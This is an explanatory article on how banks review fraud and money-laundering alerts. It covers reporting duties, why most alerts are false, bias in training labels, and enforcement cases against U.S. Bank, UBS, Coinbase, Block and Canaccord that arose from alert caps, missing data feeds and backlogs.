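# Human review of AI fraud and money-laundering alerts in banks: alert overload, decision authority and accountability

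## From a flagged payment to a decision

Banks use transaction monitoring, the automated screening of payments and account behaviour, to look for signs of fraud or money laundering. When the screening finds something unusual, it raises an alert. In alert review, bank staff investigate what caused the alert and decide what to do about it. Most alerts turn out to be false. The others can lead the bank to block a payment or send a confidential report to the authorities, and sometimes to close the customer's account.

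Fraud and money laundering are different offences, and many banks give them to different teams. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) defines fraud as intentionally deceiving someone for personal or financial advantage, and money laundering as concealing the illegal origin of money. A fraud has a victim who is losing money now. Laundering usually follows some other crime, and the launderer may look like a good customer to the bank. Two invented cases show how the review works.

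### A payment on a Friday evening

A customer uses a banking app to pay $3,200 to an account they have never paid before. Before the money moves, a statistical model calculates a score from what the bank knows about the payment, such as the amount, the payee, the device and the customer's habits. *ARMS* (2020), a paper on managing fraud rules, describes a score ŷ between 0 and 1, typically the estimated probability of fraud given the payment's features, P(y = 1 | x). Rules then convert the score into an action: accept, alert or decline. One rule might accept any payment that scores below 0.5, while another stops any payment above a risky amount. A single payment can trigger rules that contradict each other, so each rule needs a priority. *Advanced fraud detection using machine learning models* (2025) reports that one Visa product combining a model with rules screens a payment in under 600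 milliseconds.

Suppose the payment scores 0.8, an alert rule fires and the bank holds the money. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes a process for retail banks in which the alert goes first to the customer, mostly through a mobile app or a message. If the customer does not answer, it goes to a fraud analyst, who might check whether the phone is new to the account, look up the payee and try to telephone the customer. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* that the analyst also sees the model's score, but only as one piece of information among several. In their example of fraud checks on online purchases, analysts see only the hardest cases, perhaps 5% of the total.

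The hold may last minutes if the customer answers the phone and hours if not. The analyst then releases or declines the payment. Some alerts never get a decision because the specialists run out of time, and the bank drops them or adds them to a backlog.

### A pattern over three weeks

The second customer owns a café that normally deposits about $3,000 in cash a week. Over three weeks, the owner makes nine cash deposits of $9,000 to $9,800 at four branches, and most of the money leaves by wire to a company abroad. Nobody has complained, but US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and splitting up a sum to avoid that report ("structuring") is itself illegal.

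A monitoring rule that adds up cash deposits over several weeks raises an alert about the café, which a cruder rule would have missed. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which brings together the US bank supervisors, publishes a manual for bank examiners. Its chapter on suspicious activity, *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, gives the example of a badly set filter that reacts only to daily cash above $10,000. Structuring often keeps amounts just under that threshold.

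An analyst does the first-level review, then closes the alert or escalates it. For the café, the analyst opens the customer's file and compares the deposits with the business the owner described when opening the account. Sanction Scanner's *AML Alert Investigation Workflow*, a software vendor's guide, puts this review at five to ten minutes and the second-level review at two to eight hours. These are a vendor's round numbers and banks will vary, but if they are roughly right, most alerts get only a few minutes of human attention.

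The café alert goes to second-level review, where an investigator reads months of transactions, researches the foreign company and may question the branch and the owner. US regulators confirmed in a joint statement of September 2026 that banks can ask about the purpose of a transaction or the source of funds, so long as they do not reveal that a report exists, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). The investigator then recommends whether to report. A committee or the AML officer, the named person responsible for the bank's anti-money-laundering programme, makes the decision. In the United States this person is called the BSA officer, after the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law in the field. The British counterpart is the money laundering reporting officer.

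The bank decides separately what to do with the account. It can report the owner and keep the account open under closer watch, or it can end the relationship. Outside investigators sometimes ask the bank to keep the account open. FFIEC advises banks to get such a request in writing, with its purpose and duration, and leaves the choice to the bank.

If the deposits continue, the bank may report again. For years many banks reviewed every reported customer on a 90-day cycle because they mistook an old suggestion for a requirement. FinCEN (2025), the Treasury bureau that receives the reports, clarified in FAQs issued with four other regulators that no separate review is necessary. A bank that still follows the 90-day cycle files its first report by day 30 after detection, watches the account until day 120 and files the next report by day 150.

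Other people shape both cases without opening them. The analyst who spends eight minutes on the café alert did not choose the rule that raised it or the number of alerts waiting behind it. A model team builds the scores and tunes the rules. FFIEC expects changes to the monitoring settings to need approval, generally from the BSA officer or senior management, and wants someone independent to validate that the monitoring detects what it should. The business line, which owns the customer relationship and earns money from it, refers odd behaviour that its staff notice. Internal audit, the department that checks the bank's own controls, later tests whether the whole process works. In a small bank one employee may do several of these jobs, while a large bank may give each stage its own department.

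### The duty to report

The report in the café case is a suspicious activity report, or SAR. Under the federal regulation, eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a bank must file one when activity adds up to at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of the following:

- the money comes from crime, or the transaction serves to disguise money that does;
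- the customer designed the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act's requirements;
- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or does not fit the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

A bank does not have to confirm the underlying crime before it files a report. That is a job for law enforcement, and FFIEC calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment". The judgement must still rest on facts, and an alert alone is not enough. In its 2025 answers FinCEN wrote that cash deposits near $10,000 do not by themselves require a report; the bank needs at least a reason to suspect that the customer is evading the cash-reporting rule. The case against the café also includes the jump in cash, the four branches and the wires abroad. Because the standard includes the words "has reason to suspect", a bank that held the relevant facts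 but drew no conclusion from them may still have broken the rule. A hasty closure at first level can therefore matter years later.

A bank must file a report within 30 calendar days of first detecting facts that may justify one. If it cannot identify a suspect, it may take another 30 days, but never more than 60 in total. If a crime needs immediate attention, such as laundering still in progress, the bank must also telephone law enforcement at once.

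Under FFIEC's manual, the 30 days start only once someone has done an appropriate review and found the activity suspicious. The alert itself does not count as detection, since an inheritance or a house sale can also trigger a rule. Say the café alert arises on 3 March, the analyst escalates it on 10 March and the investigator concludes on 24 March that the deposits look like structuring. The report is then due by 23 April. The standard for the three weeks before 24 March is much vaguer. The bank should finish its review in a "reasonable period of time", which depends on the case. A long queue of unread alerts therefore does not necessarily breach the 30-day deadline, though the authorities do learn of suspicious activity later.

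A fraud case can also end in a SAR, because the reporting duty covers other crimes besides laundering. A bank with separate fraud and money-laundering teams can lose information at this point, and FFIEC tells such banks to keep the teams in communication.

Financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in the US government's fiscal year 2025, or about 13,000 a day, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That was up from 4.7 million the year before and 4.3 million in 2022. Casinos, brokers and money-transfer firms file SARs too. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) uses a different count, 4.1 million for the calendar year, of which banks, savings associations and credit unions filed a little over half.

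### Rules, scores and AI agents

A fixed rule is a condition that a person wrote down, such as "more than $25,000 in cash within 30 days". Its advantage is that anyone can see why it fired. A statistical or machine-learning score comes from a model trained on past data, which can combine many weak signals. Someone has to choose the threshold above which a score triggers an alert. FFIEC's manual contrasts rules with "intelligent" systems that compare customers with their own history or with similar customers, and warns against relying on history alone. For example, a check-cashing business should withdraw cash to pay it out, but one that has always deposited large amounts of cash would look normal against its own history.

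Rules and scores produce alerts, whereas an AI agent, a system built on a large language model, works on existing alerts. It gathers evidence and proposes or takes a decision, as an analyst would. *FAA Framework* (2025) presents such a system for investigating credit-card fraud, and its authors knew of no earlier system that automated this step.

Banks combine rules with machine learning. One bank described in *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021) first monitored transactions with rules alone, then added several machine-learning models. One model reduced the number of false alerts the rules raised, and another scored customers for suspicion of money laundering. Separate quality-assurance analysts assessed how good the models' output was, which the analysts who judged the alerts did not generally do.

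Many systems sold as AI still rely on rules. SymphonyAI's *The state of AI adoption in AML*, an undated vendor survey, counts automated rules as a type of AI and reports that 93% of respondents used them, while 37% used predictive models. *Tracking financial crime through code and law*, a review from November 2025, cites 2024 work in describing the replacement of rules by machine learning as more aspiration than reality.

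Adoption figures vary widely depending on what a survey counts as use. Banking Exchange's *Slow advancement of AI poses risks to fincrime defense* reported that 18% of 850 anti-money-laundering professionals surveyed by the software company SAS had implemented AI or machine learning. Chartis Research's *AI in Financial Crime and Compliance* (2025), a survey of 125 institutions made with the vendor Hawk, found that nearly all used AI in some form, but this included pilots and exploration. About a third had systems in operation for fraud prevention and 22% for money-laundering monitoring, the latter being close to the SAS figure. AI agents were rarer, with 11% of the institutions using them in money-laundering monitoring, 17% in fraud prevention and 21% in investigations. The companies behind these surveys sell the technology, so the figures are more likely too high than too low for their date.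 Use has probably grown since, as 84% of institutions in the Chartis survey planned to spend more on agents over the next two to three years.

### Why the two kinds of alert behave differently

The analyst must decide on the Friday payment within hours because releasing a fraudulent payment is hard to undo. The money may be gone, whereas the bank can release a wrongly held payment and apologise. FinCEN runs a programme that helps victims of online fraud recover funds, often from abroad. In fiscal 2025, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million to it. Foreign and domestic partners froze half of that, and $95.5 million, about a quarter of the sum reported, went back to victims.

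The pressures are reversed in the café case. If the bank closes the alert by mistake, the café remains a customer, and next month's deposits may raise another alert. A mistaken report is harder to correct. It enters a database that 464 agencies can search, and the owner cannot contest it because the bank is not allowed to disclose it.

The two teams also learn at very different speeds whether they were right. A cardholder who finds a strange charge usually complains. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the delay at a real bank, which had blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, but a large majority within a week to ten days. The investigators' findings then go back into the system as new rules or training data. As Leitão and colleagues describe, this feedback is incomplete because the bank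 may never learn whether a purchase it declined was fraudulent.

Money-laundering teams get far less feedback. The review *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) found that banks generally hear little about the reports they file. The authorities publish mostly totals. According to FinCEN, in fiscal 2025 the FBI arrested 5,957 people with ties to Bank Secrecy Act reports, and 88.6% of the cases opened by the tax authority's criminal investigators had at least one such report on the main subject. Only 11.7% of their investigations began with a report. These figures are based on arrests and investigations, not on all the reports filed. They are good evidence that investigators use the database heavily, but the café's bank cannot work out from them whether its own report was useful, or what fraction of the 4.8 million reports were.

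Banks can train fraud models on frauds that victims have confirmed, but they have to train money-laundering models largely on their own staff's decisions about earlier alerts, including the wrong ones.

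## How many alerts to raise, and why most are false

Money launderers are rare among a bank's customers, and this alone can make most alerts false even when the monitoring works well. Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 1,000 launder money. Over a year, its monitoring flags 80% of the launderers (its recall) and 2% of the innocent customers (its false positive rate), and each flagged customer produces one alert.

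The bank then gets 0.80 × 1,000 = 800 true alerts and 0.02 × 999,000 = 19,980 false ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that are true, is 800 / 20,780, or 3.85%. An analyst would open 26 alerts on average to find one launderer. Most alerts are false because the 2% error rate applies to a group 999 times as large as the group the bank is looking for.

The bank could raise its threshold. Suppose the stricter setting flags 60% of launderers and 0.5% of innocent customers:

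| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Launderers flagged | 800 | 600 |
| Launderers missed | 200 | 400 |
| Innocent customers flagged | 19,980 | 4,995 |
| All alerts | 20,780 | 5,595 |
| Precision | 3.85% | 10.7% |

The stricter setting removes almost three-quarters of the work but misses twice as many launderers. To choose between the two, the bank should look at the 15,185 alerts that only the looser setting raises. Of these, 200 are true, or one in 76, far below the average of one in 26. Statistics cannot determine whether the extra reviews are worth paying for, because that depends on what a review costs and how much harm a missed launderer does. A real bank also does not know how many launderers it has, so it cannot count the misses shown in the table.

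A better model could improve both columns at once, but it would have to be much better. For half the alerts to be true at 80% recall, the bank could flag at most 0.08% of its innocent customers, one twenty-fifth of the original rate.

Precision also depends on how common laundering is. If the same bank had 10,000 launderers and the same monitoring, its precision would be 29%. Two banks with equally good systems can therefore have very different shares of false alerts. For *The Future of Transaction Monitoring*, Redhead (2021) interviewed compliance staff, regulators and police, who estimated that 50 to 60% of the alerts raised by branch and front-office employees led to a report, against 2 to 10% for automated systems. The same effect probably helps to explain this gap, because employees refer a customer only after something has struck them as odd, so they start from a much smaller and more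 suspicious group.

### The claim that 90 to 95% of alerts are false

Writers on the subject often put the share of false alerts at 90 to 95%. *Detecting Financial Crimes*, a white paper on a Columbia University website, gives this as the average for most systems in use. Furst credits the figure to the consultancy PwC in *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post on a software vendor's blog. It probably comes from a PwC paper of September 2010, which Redhead lists among his sources for industry estimates. The others he lists are EY, Bain and McKinsey, which all sell advice to banks.

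Redhead himself gives a wider range, about 70 to 95%. In his interviews he most often heard 80 to 90%, a figure that has apparently changed little for decades. Sanction Scanner's *AI Powered Transaction Monitoring* cites a similar 2025 benchmark of 85 to 90% from the research firm Everest Group. The same page gives 30 to 45 minutes for a first-level review, but the company's workflow guide allows five to ten, so round numbers from vendors deserve some caution.

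The false-alert share is the proportion of alerts that turn out to be false. The industry calls it the "false positive rate", but in statistics that term means the proportion of innocent customers who are flagged. The example bank has a false-alert share of 96% and a statistical false positive rate of 2%. Someone who confused the two might conclude that the bank flags nearly all of its innocent customers.

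There is also no agreement on what counts as false. Redhead's definition covers alerts that investigators judge neither unusual nor suspicious. A harsher definition covers every alert that does not end in a report. EY (2018) surveyed banks, mostly about their European operations, and its figures for corporate banking show how much the choice matters:

- 69% of alerts were not worth raising;
- 15% came from data errors;
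- 10% deserved an investigation but went no further;
- 6% led to a SAR.

The false-alert share in corporate banking is thus 69%, 84% or 94%, depending on which alerts one counts as false. The share varies just as much between business lines. In retail banking 14% of alerts led to a report, in wealth management 1%, and in the markets business 0.2%. EY found that markets monitoring systems commonly went a year without an alert that led to a report.

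The best-known count of alerts comes from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an American trade group. Nineteen of its member banks, all with roughly $50 billion or more in assets, reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about 4 reports per 100 alerts. The ratio is approximate because some reports begin with an employee's referral and one report can cover several alerts. The data are also nine years old and cover only large US banks. Still, the survey supports the upper end of the popular range if "false" means "did not lead to a report".

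### What counts as a true alert

Banks rarely learn whether a customer was laundering money, so, as Redhead describes, they count an alert as true if someone filed a report on it.

Suspicious activity reports (SARs) include some innocent people, because the law requires only suspicion and a bank that reports too much runs less risk than one that reports too little. In *Greg Baer Testimony*, a statement to Congress from the banking industry's side, Baer (2017) argued that compliance officers have "powerful incentives" to file as many SARs as possible, since a filed report protects them if the customer later proves to be a criminal. The industry has an interest in lighter reporting rules, but the incentive he described is real.

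There is little evidence on what happens to the reports. Among the banks in the Bank Policy Institute survey that kept such records, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of SARs. If that median held for all 19 banks, about one alert in 600 would have led to an inquiry. The follow-up rate understates the value of the reports, because investigators can search the database without contacting the bank. Redhead cites a 2017 survey by Europol, the EU's police agency, in which about 10% of reports were likely to have immediate investigative value. Redhead also cites later estimates of 1 to 2% from former senior law-enforcement officials.

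The substitute also leaves out guilty people: those whose alerts an analyst wrongly closed, and those who never raised an alert at all.

At its looser threshold, the example bank has 800 true alerts and 19,980 false ones. If its analysts wrongly close a quarter of the true alerts and file cautious reports on 5% of the false ones, the bank files 600 reports on launderers and 999 on innocent customers. It then measures its precision as the share of alerts that became reports, which is 1,599 / 20,780, or 7.7%, twice the real figure. The apparent improvement comes entirely from reports on innocent customers. A bank that judges its monitoring by this measure can improve its score by reporting more.

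Suppose the bank then trains a model on these decisions. In the training data, 999 innocent customers are labelled "suspicious" and 400 launderers are labelled "innocent", 200 because an analyst closed the alert and 200 because the monitoring missed them. If the analysts tended to accept any explanation that came with an invoice, the model learns to treat invoices as a sign of innocence. It gives customers with invoices low scores, so they trigger no alerts and analysts get no further chance to notice the mistake.

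*Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) shows with a mathematical model that an algorithm does not always inherit the bias of the people who produced its data. It can inherit that bias if its developers train it to predict the human decision itself, or if they assume a negative outcome for everyone the humans did not select. Money-laundering models often meet both conditions. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), a study of insurance, notes that developers typically train such models to predict suspicious activity reports (SARs) because confirmed crimes are so scarce. It adds that better prediction of SARs may make compliance more efficient without reducing crime.

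Several recent papers describe the same weakness from the developers' side. *AMLgentex* (2025) notes that investigators facing many false alerts may report a transaction out of caution, which puts a wrong label into the training data. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) considers the "not suspicious" labels especially doubtful. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), which looks for money mules (people who pass on criminal money through their own accounts), could use police filings as well as analysts' confirmations, but undetected mules still remained among the supposedly innocent accounts.

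The errors are unlikely to be random. In *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), a simulation, only 14.5% of criminal payments ever receive a confirmed label, and evasive schemes receive one about half as often as standard ones. These rates are the simulator's assumptions, but the best-hidden laundering plausibly does leave the fewest confirmed examples to learn from.

### Testing below the threshold at U.S. Bank

A bank can learn something about the suspicious activity its system misses by investigating activity that did not raise an alert. In below-threshold testing, investigators take a sample from just under the alert threshold and review it as if the system had flagged it. If almost none of the sample deserves a report, the threshold is probably low enough. If much of it does, the bank should lower the threshold and hire people to review the extra alerts.

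U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the United States, ran such tests for years and did not act on the results, according to the *Statement of Facts* of the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. The bank's parent company accepted the statement as accurate in a 2018 agreement to defer prosecution.

The bank's software, SearchSpace, raised alerts in two ways. A scoring tool called Security Blanket rated each month's transactions by how unusual they were for the customer. Twenty-two rules, called Queries, flagged particular suspicious patterns. On the vendor's advice, the bank set Security Blanket to produce a fixed number of alerts a month, starting at 1,500 in 2004 and falling to 500 by 2009, although the bank was growing. It also capped alerts from the six Queries that produced the most.

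If suspicious activity doubles at a bank with a fixed alert threshold, the number of alerts goes up and somebody notices. At a bank with a cap, the number stays at 500 and the least unusual of the suspicious transactions no longer raise alerts, so the threshold has in effect gone up without anyone deciding to raise it.

The bank set the caps according to staff numbers, and acknowledged in internal documents from as early as 2005 that the limits were "increasingly based on staffing levels". For much of the period it had 25 to 30 investigators, and it still had only 32 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. In June 2013 the wire-transfer rules flagged over 57,000 customers, some of them perhaps duplicates, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100.

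The below-threshold tests had begun by 2007. In a memo of December 2009, the AML officer told the chief compliance officer that 17 of 47 tested items had led to a SAR. He gave this as 26%, but it is 36%. The sample is small, but if it was random, the true rate was very likely between a quarter and a half. He asked for a meeting about more staff, got no answer, and asked again in April 2010. Several months later the bank hired two investigators.

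By November 2011 the results were worse. Over the previous year, between 30% and 80% of the tested items just below U.S. Bank's alert threshold had led to a SAR, depending on the Query. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) gives the average as 50%. In the example bank, only one in 76 of the extra alerts from a lower threshold involves a launderer. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because suspicion is enough for a report, but that difference can't explain so wide a gap.

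Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them but lacked the investigators to handle the extra alerts. In about April 2012 the bank stopped the tests instead. According to the minutes, the reason was that most of the suspicious customers would eventually cross the threshold anyway. The employee who came up with this argument admitted that it rested on a small sample, in which fewer than half of the customers had crossed the threshold.

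A new AML officer arrived in July 2012 and ordered an end to the Security Blanket cap. In February 2013 the staff replaced it with score thresholds chosen to yield about 500 alerts a month, so the volume hardly changed. The thresholds looked as if they were based on risk, and only someone who asked how the staff had picked them would have learned that they were set to keep roughly the old volume. The caps on Queries lasted until 2014.

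The bank later reanalysed the six months before it fixed its monitoring. This look-back produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 SARs, covering transactions worth $719 million. These figures, often attributed to the caps, also reflect Western Union transfers by non-customers, which the bank had not monitored, and wider coverage by some Queries. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the late SARs, covering more than $318 million, to suppressed alerts. Part of that suppression came from a separate rule that blocked new Query alerts on any account that had triggered one in the past 90 days, however suspicious the new activity. A limited review of three Queries found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts that the bank classed as productive.

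About 9% of the look-back alerts led to a report, far below the 50% in the tests. The tests sampled only the activity closest to the threshold on four Queries, where one would expect the highest yield, while the look-back went much further down. The tests showed that the bank had set the threshold far too high, but not that half of all activity below it was suspicious. Even 9% is about twice the overall ratio of reports to alerts in the Bank Policy Institute survey.

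According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, U.S. Bancorp agreed to pay $528 million, plus another $70 million under an agreement with FinCEN. FinCEN later penalised one of the bank's executives, Michael LaFontaine, personally. The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had repeatedly warned bank officials not to base the amount of monitoring on the size of the staff, and the officials had hidden from the regulator that they were doing so.

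### Transactions that never reach the system

Below-threshold testing works only on activity the system has examined. A payment that never enters the system has no score, so changing the threshold will not reveal it.

This happened at UBS Financial Services, the Swiss bank's American brokerage. *Fincen fines UBS $125M for money laundering recidivism* (Sanneh, 2026) reported that the firm agreed to a $125 million settlement in August 2026. It had already paid $14.5 million in 2018, partly for inadequate monitoring of foreign-currency wires, and had told the authorities that a new system would solve the problem by mid-2019. The system arrived in March 2021 and did not solve it. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), the firm failed to properly monitor more than 61,500 wires, worth over $10.5 billion, between 2019 and mid-2023.

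The causes were mundane. The firm had connected the new system to a partial feed of the day's wires instead of the complete end-of-day feed. It stored details of the other party separately and matched them to the wires by a complicated procedure that could fail when someone rounded an exchange rate. At one point the payments team changed a label from "FX RECEIVED" to "FX RCVD", and wires with the new label stopped reaching the monitoring system. In a one-month sample, more than 5% of foreign-currency wires were missing from the system, and about another 12% lacked some information about the other party.

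Nobody noticed because no one was assigned to compare the wires the firm had sent and received with those the system had examined. The firm's monthly reports on the monitoring model's performance revealed no problem because they assessed the model only on the data that reached it. The firm also had no exception queue, a list of transactions the system could not process, until December 2022.

Before the new system, employees assembled a spreadsheet of wires from one type of account by hand, and wires from other accounts sometimes slipped in and raised alerts. Some analysts closed these alerts as "generated in error" or outside the scope of the check. The alerts were false for the purposes of that check, so closing them was correct. But they were also a sign of trouble, because the other accounts had inadequate monitoring of their own, and the firm never checked whether anything else was monitoring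 those wires.

U.S. Bank and UBS needed different remedies. U.S. Bank's managers had the evidence and needed more investigators. UBS needed to routinely count transactions at both ends of the data feed, and more investigators would have done little about its missing wires. Managers could not have detected either problem from the share of alerts that proved false, because that share is calculated only from alerts the bank raised.

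### What machine-learning scores have achieved

Supporters of machine learning hope it will reduce false alerts without missing more crime. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* cites a 2020 study by Jullum and colleagues of a model tested at DNB, a large Norwegian bank. The model cut manual reviews by 51% and detected 80% of the suspicious cases.

That is a substantial saving, but the 80% may mean 80% of the cases that the existing process found. If so, the example bank would go from 20,780 alerts to about 10,180 and from 800 detected launderers to 640. Precision would rise from 3.85% to 6.3%, so most alerts would still be false, and the bank would miss 160 launderers it now detects. It might use the saved hours to find others, or it might reduce its staff. A test that uses the bank's own past decisions as the standard of comparison also cannot show how many launderers the model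 would find that the old process missed.

The same difficulty affects newer methods. *JevRisk* (2026) uses a language model to assess whether a customer's activity fits what the bank knows about them, with no training on labelled cases. On 4,000 test customers it reached an AUC of 0.923. The AUC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen high-risk customer above a randomly chosen customer who is not high-risk, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Counting red flags scored 0.830, and an isolation forest, a standard technique for finding unusual data points, scored 0.898. JevRisk also matched conventional models trained on about a thousand labelled customers, which would help a bank with few reliable labels.

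Here "high-risk" means that the bank had rated the customer that way. The model's ratings therefore match the bank's well, but where they differ, the score can't be used to tell which was right. A system with a high AUC can also raise very many false alerts. The example bank's monitoring, with 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate, would have an AUC of roughly 0.89.

Researchers often test detection methods on synthetic data, where they plant the laundering themselves and so know the truth about every account. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025) tests a method for detecting smurfing, in which launderers split a sum into many small transfers through intermediaries. When the method's scores were combined with standard classifiers, around 70% of alerts were correct for most laundering patterns, while more than half the alerts from two rival methods were false. No bank in the surveys comes near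 70%. The method's quality may explain part of the gap, but the planted patterns may also be easier to recognise than real ones, and whoever generates the data decides how common laundering is. *KONTOGRAPH* acknowledges the problem of easily recognised patterns in its own simulation, where the same author designed both the crimes and the detector. Synthetic tests are useful for comparing methods, but a bank cannot use them to predict how many false alerts it will get.

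Vendors promise larger reductions in false positives. Sanction Scanner advertises 70 to 80% in the title of its page. The example bank achieves 75% just by moving from the looser threshold to the stricter one, but it misses 200 more launderers. A buyer would therefore need to know how recall changed over the same period, preferably from a sample of the activity that the new system no longer flags.

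## Matching the alert queue to the staff

When a bank sets its alert threshold, it also sets the amount of work for its analysts. A bank twelve times the size of the one in the earlier example, with the same monitoring and the looser threshold, would get 20,780 alerts a month, as many as the smaller bank got in a year. If a first-level review takes 30 minutes, those alerts would need 10,390 hours of work a month. An analyst might have 120 hours a month for reviews after meetings, training and leave, so the bank would need 87 analysts.

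Suppose the bank has 60 analysts. Their 7,200 hours a month are enough to review 14,400 alerts at 30 minutes each, so the backlog grows by 6,380 alerts a month. The analysts could instead keep up by cutting the time per alert to about 21 minutes. The manager's figures would then show no backlog, but the bank would still have too few analysts to review the alerts as thoroughly as before.

If the backlog grows for a year, it reaches 76,560 alerts. Analysts who work in order of arrival would then take more than five months to reach a new alert. Hiring the missing 27 analysts at that point would barely reduce the backlog, because a team of 87 can review only 100 more alerts a month than arrive. To clear the backlog within another year, the bank would need 114 analysts.

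These numbers depend heavily on the review time. Sanction Scanner's published estimates range from five to 45 minutes, which would require 15 to 130 analysts, so a bank has to measure its own review time. The 87 analysts do only first-level reviews. If they escalate one alert in ten and each investigation takes four hours, the bank needs 70 investigators as well.

### Ways to close the gap

Hiring more analysts lets the bank avoid cutting either its monitoring or the time spent on each review, but it is slow and expensive. The bank spends 13 hours of first-level work for every launderer it flags, and it pays for those hours every month. New analysts also need training, usually from experienced ones, so output may fall before it rises.

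Contractors start sooner and leave when the backlog is gone, so they suit a one-off surge better than a permanent shortage. They do not know the bank's customers, and if the bank pays them per alert, they have a reason to close alerts quickly. Some banks are also starting to use AI agents to add capacity.

Ranking the queue by risk lets the same staff find more launderers. If the 60 analysts worked in order of arrival, they would reach about 554 of the month's 800 true alerts. If they started with the 5,595 alerts that would also have passed the stricter threshold, they would find 600 true alerts among them. They would then have time to review 8,805 of the other 15,185 alerts and find about 116 more true alerts, for a total of about 716.

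The drawback of ranking is that if the staff shortage is permanent, nobody ever opens the lowest-ranked alerts, which has the same effect as U.S. Bank's alert caps. Nobody would notice if the ranking were wrong about those alerts, either. Analysts should therefore review a random sample of them, even though this takes time from higher-ranked alerts.

A bank can also merge all alerts on one customer into a single case, so that analysts do not open the same file twice. This may also improve decisions. If the café's cash deposits and its wires abroad raise separate alerts, two analysts may each find an innocent explanation for half of the pattern. But a merged case takes longer to review, and one wrong closure dismisses several alerts. Merging shortens the queue even if it does not reduce the hours of work, so managers should use hours to judge whether it has helped.

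Many customers trigger the same rule every month for the same innocent reason. Suppressing repeat alerts for a while after an analyst closes the first one removes some of the most tedious work, and the risk is small if the analyst was right and the customer's behaviour has not changed. Suppressing only alerts from the same rule at similar amounts would be safer than U.S. Bank's blanket 90-day suppression.

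The bank could also move to the stricter threshold. That would cut the work to about 2,800 hours, which 24 analysts could handle, but the bank would miss another 200 launderers a month. With 60 analysts available, ranking is better because they would reach 716 true alerts, compared with 600 under the stricter threshold. The argument for a higher threshold is that someone has to propose it, test the activity below it and approve it, whereas alerts at the bottom of a ranked queue can go unreviewed without anyone deciding that they should.

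Letting alerts wait costs nothing at first and does not by itself breach the 30-day reporting deadline. It is a reasonable way to absorb one busy month. But if 6,380 more alerts arrive every month than staff can review, the wait keeps growing while the launderers remain customers.

### Backlogs that reached the regulators

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase let a backlog of alerts build up before it brought in contractors. It handled 25 times as much transaction activity in November 2021 as in January 2020, according to Payments Dive. The New York Department of Financial Services (NYDFS, 2023) found that by the end of 2021 the exchange had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts, many of them months old. At 30 minutes per alert, reviewing 100,000 alerts would take 417 analysts a month.

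Coinbase hired more than a thousand contractors to "burn through" the backlog, in the words of the regulator's order quoted in Mondaq's *US Crypto Exchange Consents to $100M DFS Settlement for AML Compliance Failures*. Schulte Roth & Zabel's *NYDFS Announces $100 Million Settlement with Coinbase* says that a few contractors, presumably companies and not individuals, together cleared more than 73,000 alerts. An outside audit firm reported in July 2022 that more than half of these clearances failed a quality check. A failed check can mean poor documentation and not a wrong decision, but someone has to reopen the alert to find out. The contractors therefore saved Coinbase much less work than one would expect from the number of alerts they cleared. Coinbase paid a $50 million penalty and agreed to spend another $50 million on compliance.

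Block, the company behind the payment app Cash App, had 18,000 alerts waiting in 2018 and more than 169,000 two years later. BankersOnline's summary of New York's April 2025 order attributes this partly to Block's inability to predict how customer growth would affect the number of alerts and the staff it needed. Block filed some suspicious activity reports more than a year after the alert, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). New York fined Block $40 million (PYMNTS, *Block Fined $40 Million for Cash App’s Anti-Money Laundering Failures*).

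A rough forecast would have been easy, because alerts grow in proportion to the number of customers if customers behave much as before. At the example bank, each additional million customers brings about 1,730 alerts a month and requires seven or eight more analysts. Hiring and training take months, so the bank has to calculate how many analysts it will need when it plans the growth.

FinCEN's March 2026 order against Canaccord Genuity, a brokerage, also describes a backlog. The firm monitored trading with automatically generated reports, each listing trades that showed a particular warning sign. Until late 2021, it had four employees to review more than 100 such reports, many of them daily, and all four had other duties. For periods ranging from several months to four years, nobody reviewed the reports on basic schemes such as wash sales, in which someone trades with themselves to create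 a false impression of demand.

One report could run to 50,000 lines a day, which would take almost 14 hours to read at one second a line. The employee responsible looked only at trades of more than a million shares that also made up over half of the day's market volume in the security, and admitted choosing this filter to "manage" the work. Another employee had a report of 53 pages a day, did not know what to look for, and stopped reading it.

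When FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, asked Canaccord for evidence of the reviews, two employees falsified records, one of them nearly 400 documents. The firm later dismissed both employees. Over several years, many of the reports had not led to a single escalation, and neither the AML officer nor the head of trading compliance asked why. Canaccord failed to file at least 160 suspicious activity reports. It settled with three US regulators for $80 million, of which $5 million is suspended, according to Global Relay's *Canaccord Genuity fined record $80m by US regulators*.

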